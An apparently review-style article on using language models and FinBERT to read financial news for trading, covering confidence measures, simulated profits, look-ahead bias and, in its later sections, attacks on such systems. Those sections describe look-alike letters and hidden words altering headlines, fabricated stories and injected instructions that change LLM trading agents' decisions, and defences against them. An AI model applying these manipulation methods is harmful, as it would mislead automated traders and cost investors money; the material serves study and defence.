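The first test used 100,000 Reuters stories published after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and compared each answer with the direction of the share price that day. GPT-4o was right about 51% of the time in the fifth of stories where its inner confidence was lowest, and 64.7% of the time in the fifth where it was highest. The result is partly inflated because the stories came out between 10:00 and 14:00 but the return was measured from the opening of the market, so a story about a share that was already falling would be easy to classify.

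The second test avoided this problem by using overnight news and the next day's open-to-close return. The baseline portfolio bought shares with good news and shorted those with bad news. The other portfolios used only stories above or below a confidence cut-off. Each month, Chen and colleagues reset the cut-off to the value that would have worked best over the previous three months. The returns are before trading costs.

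| Stories used | Return per year (%) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.6 | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 49.6 | 5.15 |
| Low inner confidence | −9.8 | −0.39 |
| High declared confidence | 40.8 | 3.71 |
| Low declared confidence | −3.6 | −0.11 |

Dropping the 18% of stories with the lowest inner confidence raised the Sharpe ratio by about 20%, a statistically significant gain. Selecting stories by declared confidence lowered the ratio, though that difference could be due to chance. The evidence covers one model and 15 months, but comparing the two kinds of confidence is informative because both come from the same answers.

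Declared confidence was a poor guide to errors partly because it hardly varies. GPT-4o gave exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases. The seven models in Boustanifar and Mansouri's study gave exactly 0.80 about 30% of the time, and agreement between models did not improve when both declared high confidence. This matters in Aigner's system, which multiplies each signal's weight by its confidence. The optional language-model signal uses the confidence the model declares, so if that is nearly always 0.8, it can't reduce the weight of the model's worst scores.

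A model's declared confidence also depends partly on which answer letter it has just written. Chen and colleagues ran the same prompt 100 times on each of 500 borderline stories, at a temperature of 1 so that the answer would vary. For the same story, declared confidence was on average 0.034 higher when the model answered A than when it answered B. It was higher after A even for stories where B was the more probable answer.

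Inner confidence isn't calibrated either. In some of the tests it averaged about 0.48, equivalent to a probability of 98%, but even the most confident fifth of answers were right less than two-thirds of the time. The probabilities are useful for ranking stories, but a firm that needs true probabilities has to calibrate them on past data, as Kirtac does.

### What a confidence threshold misses

The simplest way to use confidence is to act only on labels whose confidence is above a threshold. Shasharina and Johnsen found that this fails for sentiment about a specific target, such as a company. FinBERT confidently labeled "Tech stocks flat, investors cautious, Nvidia shares rally" negative, and some of its worst errors about companies had the highest confidence.

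This is compatible with the results for inner confidence. FinBERT's confidence is about the tone of the whole headline, which is gloomy. Chen and colleagues named the company in their prompt and dropped every story that Reuters had linked to more than one company, so their test contained few of the texts on which this error is most likely.

A confidence threshold catches errors caused by conflicting or unclear wording, because the classifier then spreads its probability over several labels. It misses errors where the wording points clearly to the wrong label, as it can when a company reports a smaller loss or a record profit that is below forecasts.

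In an invented example, a classifier mislabels 150 of 1,000 headlines, 100 because they are unclear and 50 because it confidently misreads them. A firm sets aside the 200 least confident labels, which include 80 of the errors on unclear headlines and 5 of the confident misreadings. The error rate among the remaining 800 falls from 15% to 8.1%, but 45 of the 65 remaining errors are confident misreadings. Setting aside another 200 removes 20 more errors but lowers the rate only to 7.5%. The first cut makes the classifier look much safer, while later cuts mostly discard correct labels.

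Comparing several answers also misses some errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes tests that varied each question in up to ten ways, for example by changing the order of the answer options. Checks based on agreement can flag a wrong answer that changes between versions, but not one that stays the same. Seven language models that learned from similar text may also agree on a wrong label, so their correlation of 0.85 on sentiment is not evidence that they are right.

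Shasharina and Johnsen propose using the structure of the headline to decide whether to accept FinBERT's label. Their program accepts the label only if the headline names the company, contains one clear sentiment and has no sign of ambiguity, such as a contrast or a reference to the wider market. It sends all other headlines to LLaMA 3.1, with instructions to judge only the named company and to answer "neutral" if the worry is about the economy. They do not report an error rate for the program, so it is unclear how much it would help with real news.

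Even a perfect version of the program would miss some errors. "Norvale's net loss fell to 3 million from 8 million" names one company and contains no contrast, so the program would probably accept a confident negative label. Finding such errors takes a test set that includes sentences like this one, with known answers.

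## Do the trading profits reported in studies hold up?

The trading profits in studies of news sentiment are nearly always simulated, and they depend heavily on when the simulated trader buys and what each trade costs. The best-known simulation is in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. Good headlines scored 1, bad ones −1 and uncertain ones 0. The headlines date from October 2021 to May 2024, and this version of GPT-4 was trained on text up to September 2021, so it could not have read about what happened next.

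82% of the headlines came out while the stock market was closed. For these, the simulated portfolio bought shares with positive scores and shorted those with negative scores at the next opening, then closed every position at the end of the day. Lopez-Lira and Tang also calculated what the same positions would have earned between the previous close and that opening. The figures are from the October 2025 version of the study and exclude trading costs.

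| Part of the day | Average return per day | Days with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close to open | 3.06% | 93.3% |
| Open to close | 0.34% | 58% |

GPT-4 could usually tell which way the news would move prices, but nearly all of the move happened before the market opened. Only someone who knew the news in advance could have earned the 3.06%. An ordinary trader could try to earn the 0.34%, of which 0.26 percentage points came from shorting shares with bad news. The strategy still looks very good before costs, with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.97 and a total gain of about 700%.

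### Trading costs and decay

The portfolio replaces nearly all its positions every day. It trades about 190% of its capital daily, so if buying and later selling a position costs c basis points, then

net return per day ≈ 34 − 1.9 × c basis points.

At a cost of 10 basis points for buying and then selling, equivalent to Kirtac's 5 per trade, the profit is about 15 basis points a day and the Sharpe ratio falls to 1.29. The profit disappears at a cost of about 18 basis points, and Lopez-Lira and Tang report a loss at 20. Trading less, by moving the portfolio only a quarter of the way to its new positions each day, raised the Sharpe ratio at a cost of 10 basis points only to 1.34.

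The profit also shrank over time:

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices now adjust faster because more investors use language models. The timing fits, but the periods are so short that chance could explain part of the decline. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√(number of years), which is about 1 for a full year and 1.5 for five months. The drop from 2022 to 2023 could therefore be luck, but the drop from 2021 to 2024 probably isn't. If the portfolio was as volatile in 2024 as before, a Sharpe ratio of 1.22 means it earned about 14 basis points a day, less than the 19 it would have paid in trading costs at 10 basis points per position.

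According to i3-invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said that the basic strategy has probably already stopped working but might work better in less efficient markets. The interviewer also writes that the strategy was profitable even with trading costs of 25 basis points, which no longer matches the published figures unless the two count costs differently.

### Look-ahead bias in the data and in the model

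A simulation has look-ahead bias if it uses information that a trader would not have had at the time. This can happen when a news feed stamps an article 08:00 although it came out at 08:40, or when a reporter adds the closing price to a story that keeps its morning timestamp. It can also happen when a simulation uses the improved scores that RavenPack later gave its old articles, because no subscriber had those scores when the articles came out. Researchers can avoid these errors by recording when each article, edit and score became available.

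Bias in the model itself is harder to detect. The training data of a language model trained on text up to 2023 includes headlines from 2020 and later articles about how prices reacted. The model's score for a 2020 headline may therefore reflect the later price movement rather than the content of the news.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give an extreme example. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the price went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%.

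They turned this question into a general test. The prompt contains no news and lets the model answer "unknown", so a confident "up" or "down" must come from its training. For each company and date, they calculate the "lookahead propensity":

LAP = P(up) + P(down),

which is near 1 if the model thinks it remembers the day and near 0 if it doesn't. The average was clearly above zero for dates in the training period and fell almost to zero in the year after the training data ended in December 2023.

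The next step is to check whether the model's reading of headlines is more accurate on the days it remembers. Gao and colleagues estimate the regression

next-day return = a + b₁ × signal + b₂ × LAP + b₃ × (signal × LAP) + error,

where the signal is the model's rating of the headline. If b₃ is positive, the signal predicts returns better when the model remembers more, which suggests that memory is helping it.

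For headlines from the training period, a rating one step higher (for example, positive instead of neutral) went with a 0.21% higher return the next day. When the LAP was one standard deviation higher, that difference grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. In a second test, the model used earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending, and the same increase in LAP strengthened its predictions by about 12%.

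For headlines from 2024, after the training data ended, b₃ was not significantly different from zero. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation, but it is weak evidence because the LAP was close to zero for almost every company that year, which left too little variation to estimate b₃ well. The model's answers to the recall question are better evidence, because they predicted next-day returns in the training period even though the prompt contained no news.

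The test shows that memory contributes to a simulated profit, but not how much profit would remain without it. The test also works only if the service provides the probabilities of the answer tokens.

### Models that have read only the past

Researchers can measure what is left by training a model only on text from before the test. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models, with cutoff years from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web pages collected by its cutoff. The examples used to train the models to follow instructions came from the same pages, because examples written by a modern language model could have introduced later knowledge.

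They then had the models rate 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 in two ways. In the clean version, the previous year's model rated each headline, so the 2017 model rated 2018 headlines. In the biased version, the 2024 model rated all of them. The table shows the Sharpe ratios of portfolios that bought on good news and shorted on bad news, apparently before trading costs. PIT is a similar family of models from another research group.

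| Model | Clean | With look-ahead bias |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT (4 billion) | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT, tuned to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Look-ahead bias raised DatedGPT's Sharpe ratio by 14%, so most of the simulated profit did not depend on it. Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which is the extra return associated with a one-standard-deviation change in the difference between the biased and clean ratings. The bias raised the return from a similar change in the rating itself by much less, from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points.

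Some of the gap may also arise because the 2024 model reads headlines slightly better than the 2013 model. It scored slightly higher on general language tests (an average of 41.8 against 39.4). But today's leading models are far larger than DatedGPT and have probably memorized far more, so their bias could be larger.

### Two studies from 2026

Kirtac's study and *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) both tested models on news from after mid-2024 but reached opposite conclusions. The second study followed a protocol called OLIVIA. Its main model, Laya-Fin, is a decision model, which returns probabilities for fixed questions without generating text.

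| | Kirtac | Dehkordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 3,018 US companies | S&P 500 companies |
| Test period | June 2024 to January 2026 | January to July 2026 |
| Main model | LLaMA-3, fine-tuned on news and returns | Laya-Fin, fine-tuned on news and returns |
| Cost per trade | 5 basis points | 5, 10 and 20 basis points |
| Result | Sharpe ratio of 2.85 after costs | No strategy that held up after costs |

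The studies cover different shares and periods, and either difference could matter. But they also seem to use different purchase prices for the simulated trader.

### Where the return starts

Suppose the invented company Norvale closes at $20.00 on Tuesday and reports its smaller loss at 16:20. Its shares open at $20.60 on Wednesday and close at $20.62. The return from Tuesday's close to Wednesday's close is 3.1%, but a trader who reads the news on Tuesday evening and buys at Wednesday's open earns only 0.1%, which trading costs use up.

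Dehkordi and colleagues therefore split each day's return at the opening:

1 + r(close to close) = (1 + r(close to open)) × (1 + r(open to close)).

They removed market and sector effects from both parts, then calculated the information coefficient between the models' readings of the news and each part. They tested Laya-Fin, the Laya model they made it from, and three commercial decision models.

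| Model | Close to open | Open to close |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models | 0.074 to 0.077 | −0.001 to 0.002 |
| Laya | 0.037 | −0.017 |
| Laya-Fin | 0.015 | 0.010 |

The commercial models' readings matched the overnight price move but had no relationship with the move after the opening. The overnight figures are only partly forecasts, because the models read the news at 09:15 and trading before the official opening starts at 04:00, so part of the move had already happened.

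Kirtac's simulation probably includes the overnight price move. Kirtac takes returns from CRSP, a database of US share prices whose standard daily return runs from one close to the next, and does not mention opening prices. The simulation matches news released while the market is closed with the return of the next trading session, which would include the price move before the trader could buy at the opening. The timing rule sets the day of the trade but not its price. For Norvale, the simulation would record a gain of 3.1% instead of 0.1%. News released during trading hours is not affected, because the simulation does not trade on it until the next day.

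This is an inference, because Kirtac does not state the price at which the simulated trades were made. Delaying every trade by one day would be a simple check. Kirtac describes this test but reports no result. Kirtac also proposes shuffling the dates of the news, but this would not reveal the problem, because it also breaks the match between each headline and the overnight price move.

### Kirtac's other figures

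Kirtac's portfolio figures do not fit together. The LLaMA-3 portfolio gained an average of 0.34% a day with a standard deviation of 1.89%, and the test lasted about 415 trading days. Compounded, this should give

exp(415 × (0.0034 − 0.0189²/2)) ≈ 3.8

times the starting capital, a gain of about 280%. Kirtac reports 180%. The totals for the other four language models are also too low for their daily averages. If 180% is correct, the average daily gain was about 0.27% and the Sharpe ratio about 2.2.

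The stated uncertainty also looks too small. Kirtac gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.31 to 3.34 for the Sharpe ratio. With 415 days of data, the standard error should be about √(252/415) ≈ 0.78, which gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 4.4. This wider interval would still exclude zero, but it would include far more ordinary Sharpe ratios.

Kirtac repeated the exercise with free data, using news from the GDELT database and prices of S&P 500 companies. The Sharpe ratio was 0.92, and the model predicted the direction of the three-day return correctly 61.2% of the time, compared with 78.7% on the licensed data. Kirtac attributes the difference to less reliable timestamps and company names in the free data. The smaller companies in the licensed data may be another reason. The free data run only to 2024 and the test starts in June of that year, so it seems to cover seven months at most. That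 is too short a period to distinguish a Sharpe ratio of 0.92 from zero.

### OLIVIA's six safeguards

OLIVIA is an acronym of six safeguards against misleading simulations:

| Safeguard | What the researchers did | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| One-time unblinding | Locked the 2026 prices away until the plan was final | Adjusting a strategy after looking at the test data |
| Look-ahead-free states | Gave the models only information available by 09:15, and treated an article stamped to the hour as published at the end of that hour | Data that arrived late |
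| Identity masking | Removed names, dates and price moves from the news | A model that remembers the outcome |
| Validation-only selection | Chose models and settings on data from July to December 2025 | Choosing whatever did best in the test |
| Immutable plan | Stored a digital fingerprint of the plan and code, which would reveal any later change | Changing a hypothesis to fit the results |
| Audit trail | Logged every variant they tried | Hiding failed attempts |

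The blinding applied to the researchers but not to the models. Dehkordi and colleagues wrote the plan in October 2026, after the test period had ended, and the commercial models came out the same month. Some of the researchers had also seen average price reactions to news from early 2026 in an earlier study of their own.

The results show why the safeguards matter. Laya-Fin's information coefficient with the whole day's move was 0.055 in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.065 in the fourth, which would have persuaded many firms to start trading. In the blinded 2026 test, the coefficient fell to 0.020, which was not statistically significant. The coefficient of d1-ultra, one of the commercial models, fell from 0.097 to 0.039.

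After the blinded test, the researchers searched for conditions under which the models might predict the move after the opening, such as certain kinds of news or agreement between models. They tried 75 combinations of model and condition, and eight seemed to predict the move in both quarters of 2025. Trading strategies based on these eight had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 before costs. On the 2026 data, five of the eight relationships reversed direction, and every strategy lost money after costs.

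The planned strategies did no better. One bought the shares with the best readings at the opening, shorted those with the worst and closed all positions the same day. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.35 before costs and −6.03 at 10 basis points per trade, because it traded more than four times its capital every day. It would have lost money at any cost above half a basis point per trade. A strategy that bought one share and shorted another on only a handful of days had a Sharpe ratio of 1.50 after costs. But the researchers had tried 545 variants by then, and the best of many useless strategies usually looks good by luck. After adjusting for this, they estimated a 2.4% probability that its result was more than luck.

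Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the news feed used in the study. They had a commercial reason to find trading on it profitable, which makes the negative result more credible.

### Does masking hide the company?

Masking means removing names, dates and other identifying details from a text so the model can't recall what happened next. Dehkordi and colleagues replaced company names with "the company" and dates with words like "recently". They kept figures such as revenue and earnings per share because those figures are the news.

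A model can identify the company in masked news from the figures, or from details such as a drug approval or a number of stores. To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave each model 400 masked sets of news and asked it to choose the right company from four candidates of similar size in the same sector. Guessing based only on how often each company is in the news would have been right 28% of the time. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, and Laya 32%.

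A model can recognise a company without remembering its returns. The commercial model that recognised companies most often, d1-ultra, had an information coefficient of 0.026 with masked news and 0.029 with the names restored, so seeing the names made little difference. Laya, which rarely recognised the company, also matched the overnight move better than the move after the opening. Both results suggest that memory was not the main source of the commercial models' overnight scores, but neither tests memory directly. The researchers plan to test the models on news from after 21 October 2026, when all of them had already been released, but have not yet done so.

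A model's general knowledge of a company can also distort its judgement of a particular headline, even if it has no memory of the company's returns. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) cite research on this "distraction effect" in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading*. Testing on recent news does not remove it.

### Small companies

OLIVIA covers only S&P 500 companies, which many analysts and automated traders follow closely. News about smaller companies may take longer to affect prices.

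Lopez-Lira and Tang found this pattern. For most companies, the return from open to close was about 0.17 percentage points higher after a good headline than after a bad one. For small companies, those below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange, it was about 0.98 points higher. A trader who buys a small company's share after a good headline and shorts another after a bad one breaks even if buying and selling each share costs about 0.49%, compared with 0.09% for larger companies. But even without small companies and shares priced at $5 or less, the portfolio gained over 300% before costs, compared with 700% for all shares.

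Shares in small companies also cost more to trade. Kirtac assumes the same cost of 5 basis points per trade for every share, but the sample can include shares whose buying and selling prices differ by almost 20%. The strategy's size limit allows a trade of only $5,000 in the least traded shares, so a gain of 0.49% would be about $25 before costs. Zhang and Zhang list illiquidity premia, the extra returns investors receive for holding shares that are hard to sell, among the pitfalls that forecasting studies understate. In a simulation, these returns can look like a successful forecast.

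Kargarzadeh and colleagues tested a strategy for small companies with much higher trading costs. The four researchers, who also worked on OLIVIA, combined news sentiment with price data and economic indicators to choose shares from the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies. Their best result for 2025 was a Sharpe ratio of 2.33, with shares held for 40 trading days and a cost of 100 basis points per trade. A one-day strategy that worked at low costs lost its advantage at 100 basis points.

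Holding for longer makes costs less important, but this result is only suggestive because it is the best of up to 1,152 combinations tested at each level of costs: three ways of selecting shares, four sentiment models, two versions of the prediction model, eight holding periods and six ways of dividing the money. With one year of data, the best of about 60 independent strategies with no skill would have a Sharpe ratio of 2.3 on average. The combinations overlap heavily, so the number of independent ones is unknown, but it could easily be 60. A year also contains only six holding periods of 40 days. Because the strategy never shorts, some of its return comes from the market as a whole.

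### Earnings days and trading before the opening

Earnings reports are the other promising case. In the OLIVIA test, Laya-Fin's information coefficient with the whole day's move was 0.134 on days when a company was due to report earnings, compared with 0.013 on other days. It was above 0.1 on earnings days in both validation quarters, so this part of the signal did not fade. Dehkordi and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the test results, and present it as something to investigate further.

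Most of this signal was also in the price by the opening. For the commercial model d1-ultra, the coefficient on earnings days was 0.238 for the overnight move and 0.034 for the move after the opening. With 1,128 earnings reports in the test, 0.034 is about what chance could produce. Lopez-Lira and Tang found the same for earnings news. Prices moved 3.4% overnight in the direction of GPT-4's score and did not move significantly afterwards. The later move was larger for news that attracts less attention, such as share trades by a company's managers (0.26%) and dividend announcements (0.22%).

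A trader who can act outside regular hours might catch part of the overnight reaction. OLIVIA can't show how much, because it does not separate the price move before 09:15 from the move between 09:15 and the opening. The most recent news may be the most useful. The coefficient of d1-ultra with the overnight move was 0.115 when the latest article came out between 08:00 and 09:15, and 0.024 when it came out before 04:00. But fewer shares change hands before the opening, so trading then usually costs more, and the trader would be competing with programs that react within seconds.

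The OLIVIA test was also too short to rule out a weak effect after the opening. Its standard error for the information coefficient was about 0.012, so it would probably have missed a true value of 0.02. For large companies this hardly matters. If a share typically moves 1.5% between open and close, a coefficient of 0.02 means that the fifth of shares with the best scores would beat the average by about

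1.4 × 0.02 × 1.5% ≈ 0.04%,

where 1.4 is the average score of that fifth in standard deviations. Buying and selling would cost 0.10% at Kirtac's rate. For a small company that typically moves 5%, the same coefficient would be worth 0.14%, which could cover the cost of trading only if it were nearly as low as for large companies.

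## Can someone change the scores on purpose?

People can change the scores on purpose. The easiest way, which is usually legal, is for a company to choose words that classifiers score well without writing anything false. An outsider can alter a genuine headline so that a classifier scores it differently than a person would, or publish a false story. False stories are the hardest to stop, because even an accurate score of the text can be worthless to a trader.

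### Companies that write for machines

Loughran and McDonald expected managers to avoid the words on any list they knew about. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020, published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues found evidence that some do. They measured machine readership with download logs from EDGAR, the website where the US Securities and Exchange Commission publishes company filings. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day. By this measure, machines made 39% of downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016. Half of the ten heaviest users were quantitative hedge funds, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

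They then estimated, for 324,607 annual and quarterly reports filed from 2004 to 2016, the regression

negative share = b₁ × (D × Post) + b₂ × D + controls + company and year effects + error,

where the negative share is the percentage of words on the Loughran-McDonald negative list. D is the logarithm of the average number of machine downloads that the company's filings received over the previous four quarters. Post is 1 from 2012, after the list came out, and 0 up to 2010. If companies avoid the listed words because machines count them, b₁ should be negative.

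After 2011, almost six times as many machine downloads (one standard deviation higher on the download measure) went with a share of negative words, as counted by the newer word list, that was 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points lower. On average, 1.63% of words are negative, so a 30,000-word report would have about 30 fewer negative words out of nearly 490. The use of negative words from the older Harvard dictionary did not fall, which suggests that companies replaced words on the newer list with others. The words whose use fell most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined".

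The shift is small. The middle half of filings have between 1.19% and 1.98% negative words, so a change of 0.1 percentage points moves a company only slightly in a ranking. The shift was larger for companies about to raise money, which gain most from a good impression, and smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where playing down bad news is dangerous.

The download data cannot prove that machine readers caused the change, because heavily downloaded companies are also larger and more actively traded. The timing is better evidence, because the gap between companies with many and few machine readers opened only after 2011. The result held when Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced changes of chief executive. But drafts of the Loughran-McDonald article had been online since 2009, so the start date is less clear-cut than the method assumes.

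Two further tests support the same conclusion. After Google released BERT in 2018, companies with more AI-using investors reduced the share of their sentences that FinBERT, a BERT-based classifier by Yang and colleagues, labels negative. FinBERT came out only in 2020, so companies can hardly have tuned their drafts to it. In 43,462 recorded earnings calls from 2010 to 2016, voice-analysis software also rated managers of companies with more machine readers as sounding more positive, by 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation of D.

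Cao and colleagues also report that the word list predicted returns less well after 2011. Managers' choice of words may be one reason, but trading signals often weaken once they are public. Language models could make such wording choices much more effective. GPT-4o's rewordings changed many of FinBERT's labels, and *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate for fluent rewordings against models of this kind. A company could look for such wordings by testing its drafts on FinBERT.

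### Genuine headlines, altered

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested two ways of changing a headline's text without changing how it looks to a reader. One replaced Latin letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the program could not match the headline to a share. The other added negative words that a program processes but a web page does not display.

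Rizvani and colleagues simulated a system that traded ten large US shares from February 2024 to April 2025, using price forecasts and FinBERT's scores. It gained 19.22% with unaltered headlines. They then altered one company's headlines on one day, reran the whole simulation, and repeated this for every company and day.

The look-alike letters stopped the program from matching 99.1% of headlines and lowered the total return by 3.67 percentage points on average. The hidden words reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines and lowered the return by 3.18 points. The worst loss was 17.70 points. These losses are changes in the total return over 14 months, although the paper's abstract describes them as annual. The average of 3.67 points is about 3.1 points a year.

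These figures reflect the simulated system as much as the tampering. Both methods did the most damage when applied to Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, which suggests that one early trade accounted for most of the 19.22%. Altering Nvidia's headlines a day later raised the final return by 4.58 points. An ordinary data fault would do nearly as much harm to a strategy that loses a fifth of its profit, on average, when it misses one day's news about one share.

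Rizvani and colleagues also ran the test with nine other models in place of FinBERT. The look-alike letters had the least effect on OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering. They changed its final return by 0.5 points on average, compared with 2.0 for GPT-5 and 3.9 for the finance model FinLLaMA. The ranking is plausible, but some of the figures for the nine models may not be measurements. For each model, the share of days on which trading changed equals the drop in matching accuracy to one decimal place, and separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely.

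### Invented news

An attacker can also post a false story, which requires no hidden characters. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how false posts affect a trading agent, a language model that itself decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini and received price data, technical indicators and news about one of 15 US stocks. They assumed the attacker could post publicly but could not tamper with the agent or hack a news agency.

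The study covers about 10,000 decisions. The main result comes from 3,750 of them, in which 25 false texts changed the agent's decision 62% of the time. A change means any difference in the action or the number of shares, whether or not it cost money. Texts that tried to give the agent new instructions changed the decision only 14% of the time. Without any false text, the decision never changed in 150 repeated runs. In a separate set of tests, 87% of the changes went in the direction the false story implied.

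The average hides large differences:

- *The claim.* Concrete false events changed 79% of decisions, and vague claims about the market's mood 51%.
- *The stock.* The rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon.
- *The agent's plans.* A fake set of technical indicators worked 91% of the time when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but 12% when it already planned to buy.
- *The agent's settings.* In another test, false stories changed 70% of decisions in an aggressive trading mode and 28% in a conservative one.
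- *Signs of credibility.* When Wang and Saxena removed the named source or the urgent wording from one false story, its success fell from 100% to 0%. This striking result rests on one stock and five runs per wording.

The agent usually ignored a story that named the wrong company. Adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed did not protect the agent from the false claim, but these were general market news and none contradicted it.

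Changing the trading decisions did not always cause losses, because the result also depended on the market. On a $10,000 account, one false story raised the final balance by an average of $30 if it was good news and $125 if it was bad. Repeated false good news left the account with $1,309 more than it would otherwise have had, because prices rose during the two-month test. But it also made the account's largest fall from a peak 7.9 percentage points deeper.

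AutoRedTrader, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, generated false financial stories and refined them using a trading agent's reactions. The reported rates were 69% for stories that reached the agent's decision and 26.7% for stories that changed the trade. If both are shares of all the stories, about four in ten of those that reached the decision changed the trade. The tests used Bitcoin data, so these results are not directly comparable with the 62% for stocks.

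In *TradeTrap* (2025), one agent earned a total return of 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news, and 5.26% when false news was added. The annualised figures imply that the test lasted only about a month. A second agent, which followed a more fixed procedure, stayed close to its normal return. *TradeTrap* attributes this to the limits built into the agent, since the false stories still influenced its decisions.

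### Which defences help

Firms can defend against tampering by cleaning the input. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a short program that turns look-alike letters back into ordinary ones. It undid the letter swaps every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. Many systems seem to lack this step. Of four common tools for collecting web pages, three kept the hidden words and none corrected the letters. A cleaning program catches only the tricks its author thought of, and strict rules can damage legitimate headlines that contain unusual characters. Firms can also compare the text a reader would see on the page with the text the program received, and hold back any headline where the two differ.

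A confidence threshold can't replace cleaning the headlines. The hidden words raised o3's average stated confidence by 0.31, so a rule that accepts only high-confidence labels could let more of the altered headlines through.

Training a classifier on altered examples should help when the correct label is known. A developer can reword labelled sentences or change their characters, then train the classifier to give them the same labels. Neither Rizvani and colleagues nor Wang and Saxena tried this, and a classifier that resists known alterations may still fail on new ones. This training cannot help against invented news, because "positive" is the correct label for the text of a false report of a record profit.

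Using several different models helps if they fail on different texts. A firm could run o3 alongside FinBERT and have a person check the headlines on which they disagree, which should catch many altered ones. False stories are harder to catch because different models can accept the same one. When Wang and Saxena put their most effective stories into the feed as ordinary headlines, the stories changed 46% to 72% of decisions in four models from three companies. A larger model did not solve the problem either. GPT-4o ignored fake indicators that contradicted its price data, but concrete false events still changed 93% of its decisions. GPT-5 was misled about as often as GPT-4o overall (45% against 44%). Wang and Saxena did not test the leading models of late 2026, which may be harder to mislead.

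How the models work together made more difference. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three arrangements of several agents, all ending with the same trader, on eight stocks:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed by false text |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| Three analysts discuss the news, then the trader decides | 74% |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts work separately, another agent combines their views, then the trader decides | 9% |

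Discussion among the analysts gave almost no protection, perhaps because they talked each other into agreement. Keeping the analysts separate worked better because two of them looked at other kinds of evidence, so the trader received a cautious summary. But this caution may also lead the trader to dismiss dramatic stories that are true. The test included no such stories, so an arrangement that ignored every surprising story would also score 9% or less.

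Checking the source means acting only on news whose origin the firm can confirm, such as a filing on EDGAR. This would stop an invented earnings report, but also delay true stories that appear elsewhere first. Waiting for a second source also delays true stories, and it helps only if that source is independent, so two websites that repeat the same post count as one. Wang and Saxena did not test either check on real feeds, but false texts that claimed agreement among several sources changed 62% of decisions.

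How much a firm loses by waiting for confirmation depends on its strategy. A program that trades within seconds cannot wait, while Kirtac's daily strategy leaves all night to check news from Tuesday evening. Kirtac's filter for repeated stories would need a small change, because it deletes the second agency's version. A firm should record which outlets carried a story before removing the copies.

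Limits on position size reduce the damage when everything else fails. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a false story typically made the agent use about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend. A limit of $1,000 on unconfirmed stories would cut the loss from a 5% price fall from $800 to $50. It would cut gains from true stories in the same proportion. If a true story earns g on average, a false one loses l, and a fraction f of the stories are false, the average gain is

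position size × ((1 − f) × g − f × l).

If a trade gains 1% when the story is true and loses 5% when it is false, trading on unconfirmed stories is profitable only if fewer than one in six is false. Limiting the size of each trade does not change that threshold, but it keeps a single false story from causing a serious loss.

### Why a filter cannot tell from the text alone

A filter that sees only the text can catch clumsy fakes, hidden instructions and claims that contradict well-known facts. It cannot reliably catch a good fabrication, because a false report that a regulator has approved a drug can have the same wording as a true one. Bayes' rule shows the difficulty:

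odds that the story is false, given its text = odds before reading it × P(text | false) / P(text | true).

If false stories are worded just like true ones, a filter that uses only the text cannot tell them apart. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 urgent reports are false. A filter that blocks 8 of the 10 would also block about 80% of the true reports, or 792 of 990. Real breaking news also tends to have the urgent wording and named sources that lead the agent to accept a false story, so removing every story with these features would leave a news trader with little to trade on.

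In practice, fabrications are rarely perfect copies of genuine text, so a text filter is still useful as a first check. Separating the remaining cases requires information from outside the text, such as the sender's identity, a report from an independent outlet, or the company's own statement.

### How easily can false text get in?

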